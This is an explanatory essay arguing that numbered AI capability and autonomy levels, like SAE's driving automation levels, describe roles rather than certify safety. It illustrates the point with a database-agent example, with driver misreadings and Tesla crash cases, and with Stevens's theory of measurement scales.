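# Are AI capability and autonomy levels mistaken for safety assurances?

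## What a level says and what a safety assurance says

Researchers, companies and standards bodies sort AI systems into numbered levels. Some schemes rank systems by how well they perform tasks (capability), often in comparison with people. Others rank them by how much they do without a person's involvement (autonomy). The best-known precedent is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, cite it as a precedent for their levels of artificial general intelligence, or AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

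A level summarizes a good deal in one number, so buyers, lawmakers and reporters can use it to refer to a whole class of systems without reading the manual for each. Confidence that a system is safe to use comes from a safety assurance, not from its level. A safety assurance is based on evidence about the harm that one particular system may cause in one particular job. People may still read a level as a safety assurance. To tell whether they do, and whether they are wrong to, we need to distinguish a few terms.

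### A database agent as an example

Suppose a company buys an AI agent from a software vendor to maintain its customer database. An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions in some environment. This one merges duplicate records, corrects outdated addresses, and deletes the records of customers who have closed their accounts. It runs on one fixed version of a language model and has four fixed tools, for searching, editing, merging and deleting records. It cannot browse the web or send email.

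Sales and billing staff work from the same database all day, so the agent's mistakes affect customers. If it deletes a paying customer's record, the company may stop serving that person. If it merges the records of two people who share a name, one may receive the other's bills.

Staff and an agent can divide the work in different ways even when the model and tools stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a research agent whose model, tools, environment and task are the same at all five levels of autonomy. The database agent could also run at different levels. At Level 1, an employee plans and runs the clean-up, and the agent helps when asked. At Level 4, the agent plans and does the work but stops for an employee's approval before it deletes anything. At Level 5, it works through the night on its own, and the staff can only read its log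 and switch it off.

### Level, capability and autonomy

A *level* is a numbered class in an ordered scheme, which someone assigns to a system by stated criteria. What the number means depends on the scheme. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user of a Level 4 agent acts as an approver. In SAE International's, a Level 4 feature does all the driving within limited conditions and needs nobody ready to take over. In Morris and colleagues', a Level 4 system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Only the last of these definitions is about how well the system does its work.

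*Capability* is what a system can do in testing, whether or not it is allowed to do it in use. Suppose testers give the database agent a copy of the database and find that it can empty the customer table with one command. It has that capability even if the company's settings block the command on the live system. Morris and colleagues grade this potential and leave deployment out of their definition. They also warn that a system may perform below its level in practice, for instance when most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best results.

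*Autonomy* is how far a system's developer or operator lets it act without human involvement. Feng and colleagues define it by the developer's design, and their "user" is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. Morris and colleagues describe styles of interaction between people and AI, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone.

Capability and autonomy can vary independently. The company could require a very capable agent to ask before every change, or let a much weaker one correct postcodes all night without supervision.

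### Descriptive schemes and certificates

A *descriptive scheme* classifies systems by kind without requiring them to be safe. Sorting road vehicles into cars, buses and lorries is descriptive, since a bus with worn brakes is unsafe but still a bus. SAE International calls its driving levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues likewise classify the user's role without setting a safety standard.

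ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines an "integrity level" as a degree of confidence that a system meets a particular claim about reducing risk. Each level has a set of requirements, and the standard also defines an independent authority that certifies whether a system complies with them. AI capability and autonomy levels use the same word and style of numbering, so an engineer familiar with integrity levels might expect them to come with a claim, a list of requirements and a checker too.

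A *certificate* is a statement by a named body that it has checked a system against stated requirements. Whether it is evidence of safety depends on those requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the general vocabulary for this kind of checking, defines a requirement as a stated need or expectation, which may be detailed or general. A laboratory could truthfully certify that the database agent encrypts every record it touches, but that certificate would give no information about wrong deletions. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the standard's note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

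Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for an agent's autonomy. An outside body would test the agent and state the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. Feng and colleagues distinguish this certificate from proof that the agent is safe, but they think it could help in arguing for safety. For example, if an agent reliably consults its user before acting, a developer can cite that as evidence that it is safe in a high-stakes setting.

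### Safety assurance and safety case

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. In their definition, a claim may include a property of the system, limits on the value of that property, the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, how long the claim applies, and under what conditions. A *safety assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the risk of harm from a given system in a given use is below a stated limit.

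The database agent's vendor might claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's deletions will remove the record of a current customer (the figures are invented). The claim would apply until 30 June, as long as the model and tools stay the same and the company backs up its database every night.

A trial could provide evidence for such a claim. Suppose testers check 30,000 of the agent's deletions and find no errors. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher error rate would make that chance smaller still. The testers can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, provided that the trial deletions resemble the real ones and that one error does not make another more or less likely.

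Those provisos have to be justified in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, which appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), ends with "safe for a given application in a given environment". For the database agent, the safety case would include the trial results, the reasons for thinking that the trial resembled ordinary use, and an account of what happens when the agent deletes the wrong record. That account matters because risk depends on how severe a harm is as well as how likely it is. A wrong deletion may take an employee ten minutes to fix if there is a backup from the night before, but without one the record may be lost permanently.

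### What an assurance has to name

The invented claim and its evidence can be laid out as a list of seven things.

| What an assurance names | For the database agent |
|---|---|
| System version | The model version and the four tools |
| Use and setting | Merging, correcting and deleting records in the live database, with a backup every night |
| Harm | Loss of a current customer's record |
| Risk limit | Fewer than one wrong deletion in 10,000 |
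| Evidence | 30,000 trial deletions with no wrong one, and reasons to think the trial resembled real use |
| Who checked it | The vendor, the company or an outside laboratory, by name |
| When it expires | 30 June, or earlier if the model, the tools or the backups change |

The label "Level 4 agent" fills in only part of one row, use and setting. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, it gives the user's role. Morris and colleagues point out that the interface, task, scenario and user all substantially affect risk, and agents at the same level can differ in every one of them.

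Unlike the other entries, the risk limit cannot come from a test. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. A mail-order firm might accept one wrong deletion in 10,000, while a hospital using the same software for patient records might not, even if both understood the software correctly.

ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of checks by who performs them. The vendor's own tests are a first-party activity, even if the vendor hires a consultant to run them. A trial by the company before it buys the agent is a second-party activity, because the company has a user's interest in the result. Tests by a laboratory that neither supplies the agent nor intends to use it are a third-party activity. *What is certification?* (2021), a short explainer from the International Accreditation Forum, explains that "certification"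 refers to a third-party statement.

An expiry date matters because software changes. ISO/IEC added "expiry" to their defined terms in the 2020 edition. Feng and colleagues propose tying each autonomy certificate to the agent's technical specification and its environment. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the database agent, the developer adds a new tool that can manipulate a database, so the certificate may no longer be valid and the developer has to renew it. The issuer of a level can therefore attach a version and a renewal rule to it, but the level would still not specify a harm or a risk limit.

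### Three inferences that turn a level into an assurance

A manager at the company who knows only the agent's level can still conclude that the agent is safe. The manager can reach that conclusion in three ways, each relying on a premise that is usually unstated.

The manager might reason that a low level means a human is in charge, and that the system is therefore safe. They might think this about the agent at Level 1, or on hearing that it runs at Level 4 rather than Level 5 because an employee approves every deletion. The level assigns the employee a role. To infer safety from that role, the manager has to assume that the employee looks at each record before approving, can tell a closed account from an open one with what is on the screen, has the time to do it, and is free to refuse. The manager also has to assume that approval covers every action that can do harm. Here the employee approves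 deletions but not merges, and a wrong merge can send one customer another's bills. The inference therefore depends on the human role in the definition working as an effective control in practice and catching enough errors to keep the risk below the limit. Where the scheme lets one AI agent act as another's user, the manager also has to assume that the approver is a human.

People may infer from a high capability or autonomy level that a system is good enough to be left alone. If the vendor reports that the agent outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults at database work, the manager may decide to let it run overnight, assuming that the test results carry over to this database and that being better than nearly every clerk is good enough for the job. If the vendor instead sells the agent as Level 5 for autonomy, the manager may make the same decision, assuming that developers let an agent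 work alone only after it has shown that it can do so reliably. In both cases, the manager tacitly assumes that a high level is given only to systems whose remaining errors are rare and mild enough for the use in question.

A person can be reassured by both low autonomy and high capability without contradiction. But someone who applies both lines of reasoning to a single autonomy scale will be reassured by an agent at either end of it.

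A vendor's brochure might call the product a "Level 4 agent" and print the table of definitions beside it, perhaps credited to a university or a standards body. Because the scheme looks official, the manager concludes that the agent has passed some kind of check. This assumes that someone other than the vendor examined this particular agent before it received its level, and that they examined its safety as well as its fit with the definition. Both assumptions would be true if an outside laboratory had run the 30,000 trial deletions and compared the result with a published limit. Only the first would be true if the laboratory had merely confirmed that the agent stops for approval before it deletes a record. Neither would be true if the vendor's marketing department had read the definitions and picked the level that seemed to fit.

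## Driving automation levels and how they were misread

Carmakers, regulators, journalists and drivers have used SAE International's driving automation levels since 2014, so we have more than a decade of experience with how people read them. People misread the levels themselves, misunderstand the names carmakers give their products, and misjudge how far to trust a car that has driven well so far. These mistakes can all lead to the same behaviour behind the wheel, and critics of the levels do not always distinguish between them.

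### From undersea robots to cars

Engineers numbered levels of automation long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, includes a ten-level scale. At Level 1, the human does the whole job. At Level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at Level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At Level 10, the computer acts on its own and informs the human only if it decides that it should. The scale ranks ways of dividing decisions between an operator and a machine, so a machine can be at any level whether its decisions are good or bad.

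Sheridan later objected to some uses of levels of automation. In 2018 he wrote that they were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave the US categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context. Canellas and Haga quote both remarks in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM and one of the sharpest attacks on the driving levels.

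The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own five driving automation levels, numbered 0 to 4, in its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. At Level 1, the car automates single functions that work independently, such as cruise control. At Level 2, at least two automated main controls work together, so the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time but must still watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and gives the driver time to take back control, and a Level 4 car drives itself for an entire trip. The agency wanted to clear up confusion between several technologies developing at once, and to tell others which of them it was working on.

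NHTSA included safety in some of these definitions. A Level 3 vehicle "is designed to ensure safe operation" while it drives itself, and at Level 4 "safe operation rests solely on the automated vehicle system". A reader in 2013 could reasonably have taken a high level as a promise of safety. But the agency was still planning the research it hoped to use to develop performance requirements, and it thought it was too soon to tell whether anyone could build a car that drove itself safely in all environments.

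SAE International says its task force largely adopted a set of driving automation levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). It added Level 5, which BASt did not have, along with supporting definitions and examples. SAE published the result in January 2014 as J3016. The US Department of Transportation then used J3016's six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

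The change from NHTSA's levels to SAE International's gave some cars a different level, although the cars themselves had not changed. NHTSA had classed electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, as a Level 1 technology. SAE leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A car with stability control and no other automation therefore went from Level 1 to Level 0. NHTSA had made stability control compulsory on new light vehicles from the 2011 model year, after years of research on it. The case for its safety came from that research and did not depend on the car's level.

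SAE International revised J3016 in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The first version used the term "driving mode" for the conditions in which a feature works, and later versions replaced it with the broader term "operational design domain". The 2021 revision, made jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who support a vehicle remotely, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). SAE International and ISO began work on a successor in August 2023, but the 2021 edition was still current in July 2026.

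### Four questions and six levels

SAE International's J3016 defines levels of automation for the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task does not include decisions about where and when to travel. The levels differ in who does each part of the task, who takes over when the system cannot continue, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions.

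| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
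| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For the person in the driver's seat, the largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a Level 1 feature. Combining it with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, makes Level 2. The driver may then not need to steer or use the pedals, but must still watch the road for hazards the system misses, such as a stopped lorry. At Level 3, the system must detect such hazards, so the person may stop watching the road. They must still respond when the system requests help, and to obvious faults in the car, such as a broken suspension part, even without a warning.

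A Level 4 feature does not need a human to take over. If something goes wrong, or if the car is about to leave the conditions the feature can handle, the feature brings the car to what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". It might pull onto the hard shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for roadside assistance. The people in the car are passengers while the feature is on. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the feature can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

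These levels apply to individual features, and one car may have features at different levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. On the way to work, the owner might drive, then be on call to take over in a traffic jam, then drive again, and finally get out while the car parks itself. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be accurate only for the parking.

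The operational design domain matters at least as much as the level number. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, since barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that the human's role and the driving conditions are separate matters, and that J3016 combines them in one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore has to give both the level and the domain. News reports and advertisements that mention only the level leave out half of the description J3016 requires, even before any question of safety comes up.

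### The maker's intent fixes the level

In J3016, the manufacturer sets the level of a car's feature. SAE International explains that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could verify one. The manufacturer decides what the feature is for, what the user has to do and in which conditions it should work, and those decisions determine the level. The manufacturer would normally draw on what it learned in development and testing, but J3016 does not set a score that the feature has to reach.

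Poor performance therefore does not automatically change the level. A Level 4 feature that brakes late at junctions and keeps hitting other cars is still a Level 4 feature, though a bad one. SAE International gives milder examples. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because there is one road it cannot manage. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver sits at the wheel and intervenes when it makes mistakes. The same rule applies to people, so someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the person who is ready to take over.

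However, the maker cannot choose just any level. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote operator to take over when it fails, it is at Level 3, regardless of how it is marketed. A buyer can learn from a correctly assigned level which jobs the manufacturer designed the system to do and which it left to the user, but not how well either will do them.

SAE International's first guiding principle for J3016 is that it should "be descriptive and informative rather than normative". SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant" because it does not meet the definition of Level 4, and adds that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. By the same reasoning, meeting the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature safe.

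SAE International was less careful when it addressed the public. In 2019 it released a chart to explain the levels to consumers. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) reports that the committee wanted to explain each level's features and how they relate to "consumers' increased safety and convenience". It also calls Level 5 "full vehicle autonomy", although J3016 now avoids the word "autonomous" as misleading. Consumers who learned about the levels from this announcement would have read a promise of greater safety and none of the warnings in J3016. The chart did use two colours to separate features that need human supervision from those that do not, which is the distinction drivers most need to know.

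### Jobs that people may be unable to do

The problems described so far arise when people read more into a level than its definition contains. Canellas and Haga, who have studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, argue that Level 2 is dangerous even when everyone understands it.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, and the driver does the rest. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation," in which designers automate as much as the technology permits and assume that a human can do what remains. Here, the driver's job is mostly to watch a machine that rarely needs help, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot do this for long. The driver also has to judge when the system can't handle a situation, without being able to see how it works, and then take over the whole task immediately.

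Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a worker on a two-person team. Only the worker's colleague has the instructions for the assignment, and the colleague may stop without notice, leaving the worker to finish it at once. If the team fails, it is entirely the worker's fault. Most people would not accept those terms at work, but Canellas and Haga think the definition of Level 2 imposes them on drivers.

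Part of their criticism goes too far. They write that the levels focus only on what the automation can do, and cite the names, from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation". That is true of the names, but the definitions describe the user's role at every level in as much detail as the system's. The more serious problem is that a definition can assign a role to people without any evidence that they can perform it. A manager who lets an AI agent run because an employee approves its actions likewise assumes that the employee can perform that role.

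It is harder to establish that the levels cause crashes. Canellas and Haga rely on earlier automation research and on the crashes that had happened by then. They do not compare cars whose designers used the levels with cars whose designers did not, and a company could have built a self-steering car and blamed the driver for crashes without ever reading J3016. There is some evidence that the levels may influence what companies set out to build. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with seven experts from universities, vehicle companies and public bodies in Europe. They report that manufacturers use the levels in early meetings to set goals for new models, then switch to describing specific features as development goes on. A workshop this small cannot establish how often the levels affect what gets built, or whether the resulting cars are worse.

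In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman (2021), a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, finds many of the same weaknesses but does not want to discard the levels. He accepts that a Level 2 or 3 vehicle might be safe, but argues that one that does only what the definition requires is unlikely to be safe. He therefore asks what manufacturers need to add.

For Level 2, Koopman adds a requirement for a system that makes sure the driver is paying enough attention. J3016 treats such monitoring as useful but optional. The manufacturer would have to show that the monitoring is effective. Koopman does not specify a technology, such as cameras that track the driver's eyes, because in 2021 nobody yet had enough data from real roads to know what worked. Drivers supervise a system less well the more reliable it is, so better automation makes it harder to keep them attentive.

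At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must still respond to some failures without any warning from the system. Koopman imagines a wheel coming off in fast rush-hour traffic while the driver is absorbed in a film or a video game. The driver might feel the thump but would need time to grab the steering wheel and work out what was happening, and by then the car would probably have hit the nearest vehicle. J3016 allows manufacturers to protect the driver against this but does not require it.

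Koopman describes several ways to close the gap. The manufacturer could monitor whether the driver is able to take over, even while the car is driving itself. Or it could restrict the feature to places where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, such as a slow traffic jam, and make the car detect every relevant failure and stop by itself. If the manufacturer can guarantee that the car will always reach a minimal risk condition without help, it has built a Level 4 system.

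Even Level 4 vehicles can differ greatly in safety. Koopman contrasts a vehicle that pulls over every kilometre and waits for a human to drive it back up to speed with a robotaxi that never fails within its permitted area. The first may spend much of its time on the hard shoulder, which is a dangerous place to wait. Both can qualify as Level 4, so the level would not help a passenger choose between them.

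### Three reasons to look away from the road

Suppose a driver using a Level 2 feature on a motorway starts reading messages on a phone. The driver may have misread the level, perhaps because an advertisement called the car "Level 2+", which sounded close to Level 3. Or the driver may have misread the product's name and assumed that a feature with "pilot" in its name can drive the car by itself. Or the driver may know what the manual requires but have stopped expecting trouble after making the same journey 200 times without incident.

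The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer definitions in J3016 might help a driver who has misread the level. A ban on certain product names would help only drivers misled by those names. A driver who has grown complacent through experience may need monitoring or a different design, because no label caused the mistake. A survey that measures only whether drivers look away cannot show which remedy would work.

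#### Misreading the level

There is good evidence that people misread the levels, but much of it concerns professionals. SAE International made corrections in 2021 to address "frequently misunderstood concepts". Koopman found J3016 misquoted so often, including in standards and regulations, that he wrote a guide to debunk the myths. One common myth is that a Level 3 driver is supposed to catch objects the system misses. Detecting objects is the system's job as long as it is working normally. Someone who believes the myth would think Level 3 has a human safety check that it lacks.

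Other people treat the levels as points on a continuous scale. Kim and colleagues found suppliers advertising "L2+" systems, which are still Level 2, although the plus sign suggests that they are nearly Level 3. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they blur who is responsible for what. A driver who thinks the plus sign means they can watch the road slightly less has made the mistake this rule is meant to prevent. The newest features make that mistake easier to make. Some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and some even start lane changes themselves, so they may feel much the same as Level 3 to the driver.

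Specialists can also disagree about how to classify a feature. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1 and describe it as helping to keep the car centred in its lane. SAE International uses the term for a system that intervenes only momentarily, and leaves it out of the levels. Both descriptions fit real products that carmakers sell under similar names. If a peer-reviewed article on the levels can differ from SAE's J3016 on this point, a car buyer is unlikely to classify the feature correctly.

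There is less research on how ordinary people understand the levels themselves. Kim and colleagues cite Seppelt and colleagues (2019), who looked for better names for the levels. People understood "no driving automation" and "full driving automation", and they understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance". For Levels 2, 3 and 4, the researchers found no name that worked best. The confusion was therefore greatest at the middle levels, where the driver's duties change most and which include the cars people can buy.

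Car buyers may come across the levels in the news, in advertisements or from a salesperson, but many drivers may never use them to decide how to behave. Kim and colleagues examined the owner's manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. The manuals used the manufacturers' own names for the systems and did not mention the levels.

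#### Misreading the product name

Harms and colleagues (2021), as reported by Kim and colleagues, found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" than when it contained "assist" or "assistant". This is evidence about the effect of names rather than levels, since a carmaker can sell the same Level 2 feature under either kind of name.

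Many driving systems have names that suggest more than they can do. In a 2019 review for the European car safety programme Euro NCAP, also reported by Kim and colleagues, four out of ten vehicles used the word "pilot" for Level 2 functions. SAE International advises against several popular terms for a similar reason. People use "self-driving" for a car with nobody in it, a car whose occupant is not driving, and a car that automates any part of the driving, so a driver cannot tell from the word whether it is all right to look away.

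Harms and colleagues also found that 92 per cent of consumers in Europe thought many car brands were already selling self-driving cars. No car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market, so they were wrong. The figure does not show why they thought so. Some may have seen a product name or a news report about prototypes, and others may have counted lane centring as self-driving. Citing the 92 per cent as the share of people who misunderstand the SAE levels would be a mistake, because these consumers could have given the same answer without having heard of the levels.

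#### Trusting a car that has driven well

Owners' direct experience of the product may teach them to rely on it. In 2018, McDonald, Carney and McGehee surveyed 1,212 vehicle owners about driver assistance systems for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. The researchers report, in a passage that Canellas and Haga quote, that drivers were willing to do other things, look away from the road or rely on the technology instead of driving with ordinary care. They suggest this "may indicate lack of understanding or appreciation" of the driver's continuing duty to pay attention.

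The survey cannot show whether drivers look away because they don't know the rules or because they have grown complacent, since both kinds of driver would report the same behavior. The owners had also seen the product's name and advertising before they used it, so the survey cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of marketing. To do that, researchers would have to follow new owners over time or give people the same system under different names. The survey is still relevant to safety, because a system that is safe only under constant supervision is less safe when drivers look away, whatever their reasons.

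Good experience is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 2,000 journeys. A driver who makes 200 journeys has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one. That driver may report that the car has been perfect, and so may most other users. If they all then stop watching the road, the system will make mistakes at the same rate, but fewer drivers will be ready to correct them.

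These findings are strong evidence that drivers overestimate what their cars can do, and some evidence that product names are to blame. There is much less evidence that the SAE number is the cause. The clear misreadings of the number come from people who work with it, including the companies that advertise with it and the officials who cite it in rules.

### Tesla and the attentive driver

Tesla's responses to fatal crashes show how a company can rely on the role that Level 2 gives the driver. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla denied responsibility, saying that Huang knew Autopilot was not perfect and that the crash could only have happened if he "was not paying attention to the road". When Canellas and Haga wrote about the case, they counted six fatal crashes involving automated vehicles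 from Tesla and Uber, five of which involved Teslas operating at Level 2.

Tesla had responded similarly before. After fatal crashes in China and Florida in 2016, it pointed out that the car reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turn on Autopilot. After another fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, it claimed that attentive drivers who use Autopilot properly are safer than those who drive without it. These statements fit the definition of Level 2, in which the driver supervises the system at all times.

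The J3016 levels do not fit so well with what drivers hear when they buy the car. Canellas and Haga argue that companies sell people the fantasy of sometimes being a passenger, while treating them as the fully liable driver at all times. In J3016, a person in the car becomes a passenger only at Levels 4 and 5. A driver who came to feel like a passenger at Level 2 may have got that impression from the product's name, its advertising or months of smooth driving. Knowing what Level 2 meant would have corrected that impression.

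The 2019 statement is the closest of these to a claim about safety, but it applies only to attentive drivers. If Autopilot is safer than unassisted driving only for them, its effect on road safety depends on how often drivers pay attention while using it. To measure that effect, Tesla would need data on all its drivers, including those who look at their phones. Averaging over only the careful ones would be like testing the database agent only on nights when an employee happened to be checking its work.

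Uber responded differently after a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018. It installed new systems to detect inattentive drivers, the kind of precaution that Koopman later recommended for Level 2. Canellas and Haga consider such precautions central to liability. By their account, a court may hold a designer liable for failing to take a precaution if scientists already knew of a systematic connection between that precaution and the accident. They believe that nearly 70 years of research had established this connection for systems that depend on human supervision.

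This opinion article argues for what courts should find. It does not report a ruling against Tesla, and it cannot settle who was at fault in any particular crash. It explains why the automation level cannot settle fault either. "Level 2" means that the manufacturer gave the driver the job of watching the road, but a court may still ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that many drivers would fail to do it.

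### What the levels gave law and engineering

Lawyers and engineers still have good reasons to keep the levels. They need to agree on who was supposed to be doing what before they can argue about responsibility, and ordinary language describes this poorly. SAE International notes that some people call only Level 5 systems "autonomous", others use the word for every level, and some US state laws have used it for roughly Level 3 and above. Two legislators could vote for the same rule on "autonomous vehicles" while thinking of different cars. A rule that instead applies to features at Level 3 and above covers those in which the system monitors the road.

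A person's role under the levels also does not depend on how well they perform it. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver, and a sleeping user of a Level 3 feature is still the person who should have been ready to take over. If neglecting a role changed it, no one could be held to have failed in it. A court or an insurer can therefore compare what happened with a fixed description of each person's duties. SAE International calls this description "technical rather than legal", so liability still depends on each country's law.

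Engineers benefit in similar ways. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE International's tenth-anniversary report, credits J3016 with establishing common terms for technical work and later expanding to recognise the human's part in driving automation. SAE International has an interest in that account, but Kim and colleagues, who criticise the levels at length, also conclude that they have made communication easier. In their workshop, policymakers used the levels to explain the technology to the public and to begin drafting rules, then moved to specific features and requirements when they needed precision. Here the level identifies which systems a rule covers, and the requirements are set separately.

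Several organisations and researchers have proposed simpler schemes for the public. BASt, whose levels SAE International had adopted in 2014, published a scheme for ordinary users in 2021 with three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. Euro NCAP uses the same three terms. Koopman's proposed vehicle automation modes are compatible with the SAE levels but put more emphasis on what a driver needs from the car. Kim and colleagues would keep a detailed scheme for experts, which separates the system's abilities and conditions from the human's responsibilities, and give everyone else a few named modes without numbers.

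Removing the numbers would probably discourage people from treating the scheme as a ladder, and a word like "assisted" makes it clearer that the driver is still driving. But people could still mistake a description for an assurance. In BASt's automated mode, the vehicle has full responsibility until it prompts the driver to take over. A driver could easily conclude that someone must have checked that the vehicle is fit for it, and would need crash data or test results to find out whether anyone had. In most countries, separate safety standards and authorisation laws cover that checking.

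## What kind of measurement a level is

When Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute described three driving modes to the public, it gave them names instead of numbers. Most schemes for AI systems use numbers, so anyone can average them, subtract one from another or plot them on a chart. Whether the results mean anything depends on the rule used to assign the numbers.

### Four kinds of scale

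In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in 1940. One of them held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add two sensations together. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped invent. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the members were really disagreeing about the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and sorted scales by what their numerals represent.

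His test is whether a scale still works after its numerals are changed. The fewer kinds of change a scale allows, the more information its numerals carry. A football team can swap all its shirt numbers around, and they will still identify the players. Swapping the hardness numbers of diamond and talc would put the minerals in the wrong order, but a geologist could double or square every number on the scale and the harder mineral would still have the higher one.

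| Scale | What the numerals record | Permissible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same and which differ | Any one-to-one replacement | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
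| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length and weight |

A statement about the numerals describes the world only if it stays true under every permissible change of numerals. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length as an example, since inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units. If one rope is twice as long as another in inches, it is also twice as long in centimetres. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

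Levels of capability and autonomy are ordinal at best. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents that send email, run commands and manage files, calls schemes like Mirsky's six levels of agent autonomy, L0 to L5, "ordinal scales". On Mirsky's scale, an L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. An L3 agent can also recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. L3 is clearly above L2, but these definitions give no unit for the distance between them, so nobody can say whether it equals the distance from L3 to L4.

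The number of levels is a convention. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of agent capability and acknowledges that other organizations may prefer a different number. If a company split Level 3 in two, every agent above Level 3 would move up one level without having changed.

### Averages of levels

Suppose fleet X has one agent at Level 1 and one at Level 5, while fleet Y has two agents at Level 4. The mean level is 3 for X and 4 for Y, so a manager might report that Y is the more autonomous fleet. If the five levels were instead labeled 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, their order would be the same, but the mean would be 50.5 for X and 10 for Y. The ranking of the fleets would reverse even though no agent had changed.

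An average of levels is therefore meaningless. So are the claims "Level 4 is twice as autonomous as Level 2" and "this upgrade was a bigger step than the last one", because they also depend on which numbers are used to label the levels. The manager can still say that the most autonomous agent is in fleet X, or that fleet Y has no agent below Level 4, because both statements depend only on the order of the levels. For a larger fleet, the manager could report how many agents are at each level, which stays true however the levels are labelled.

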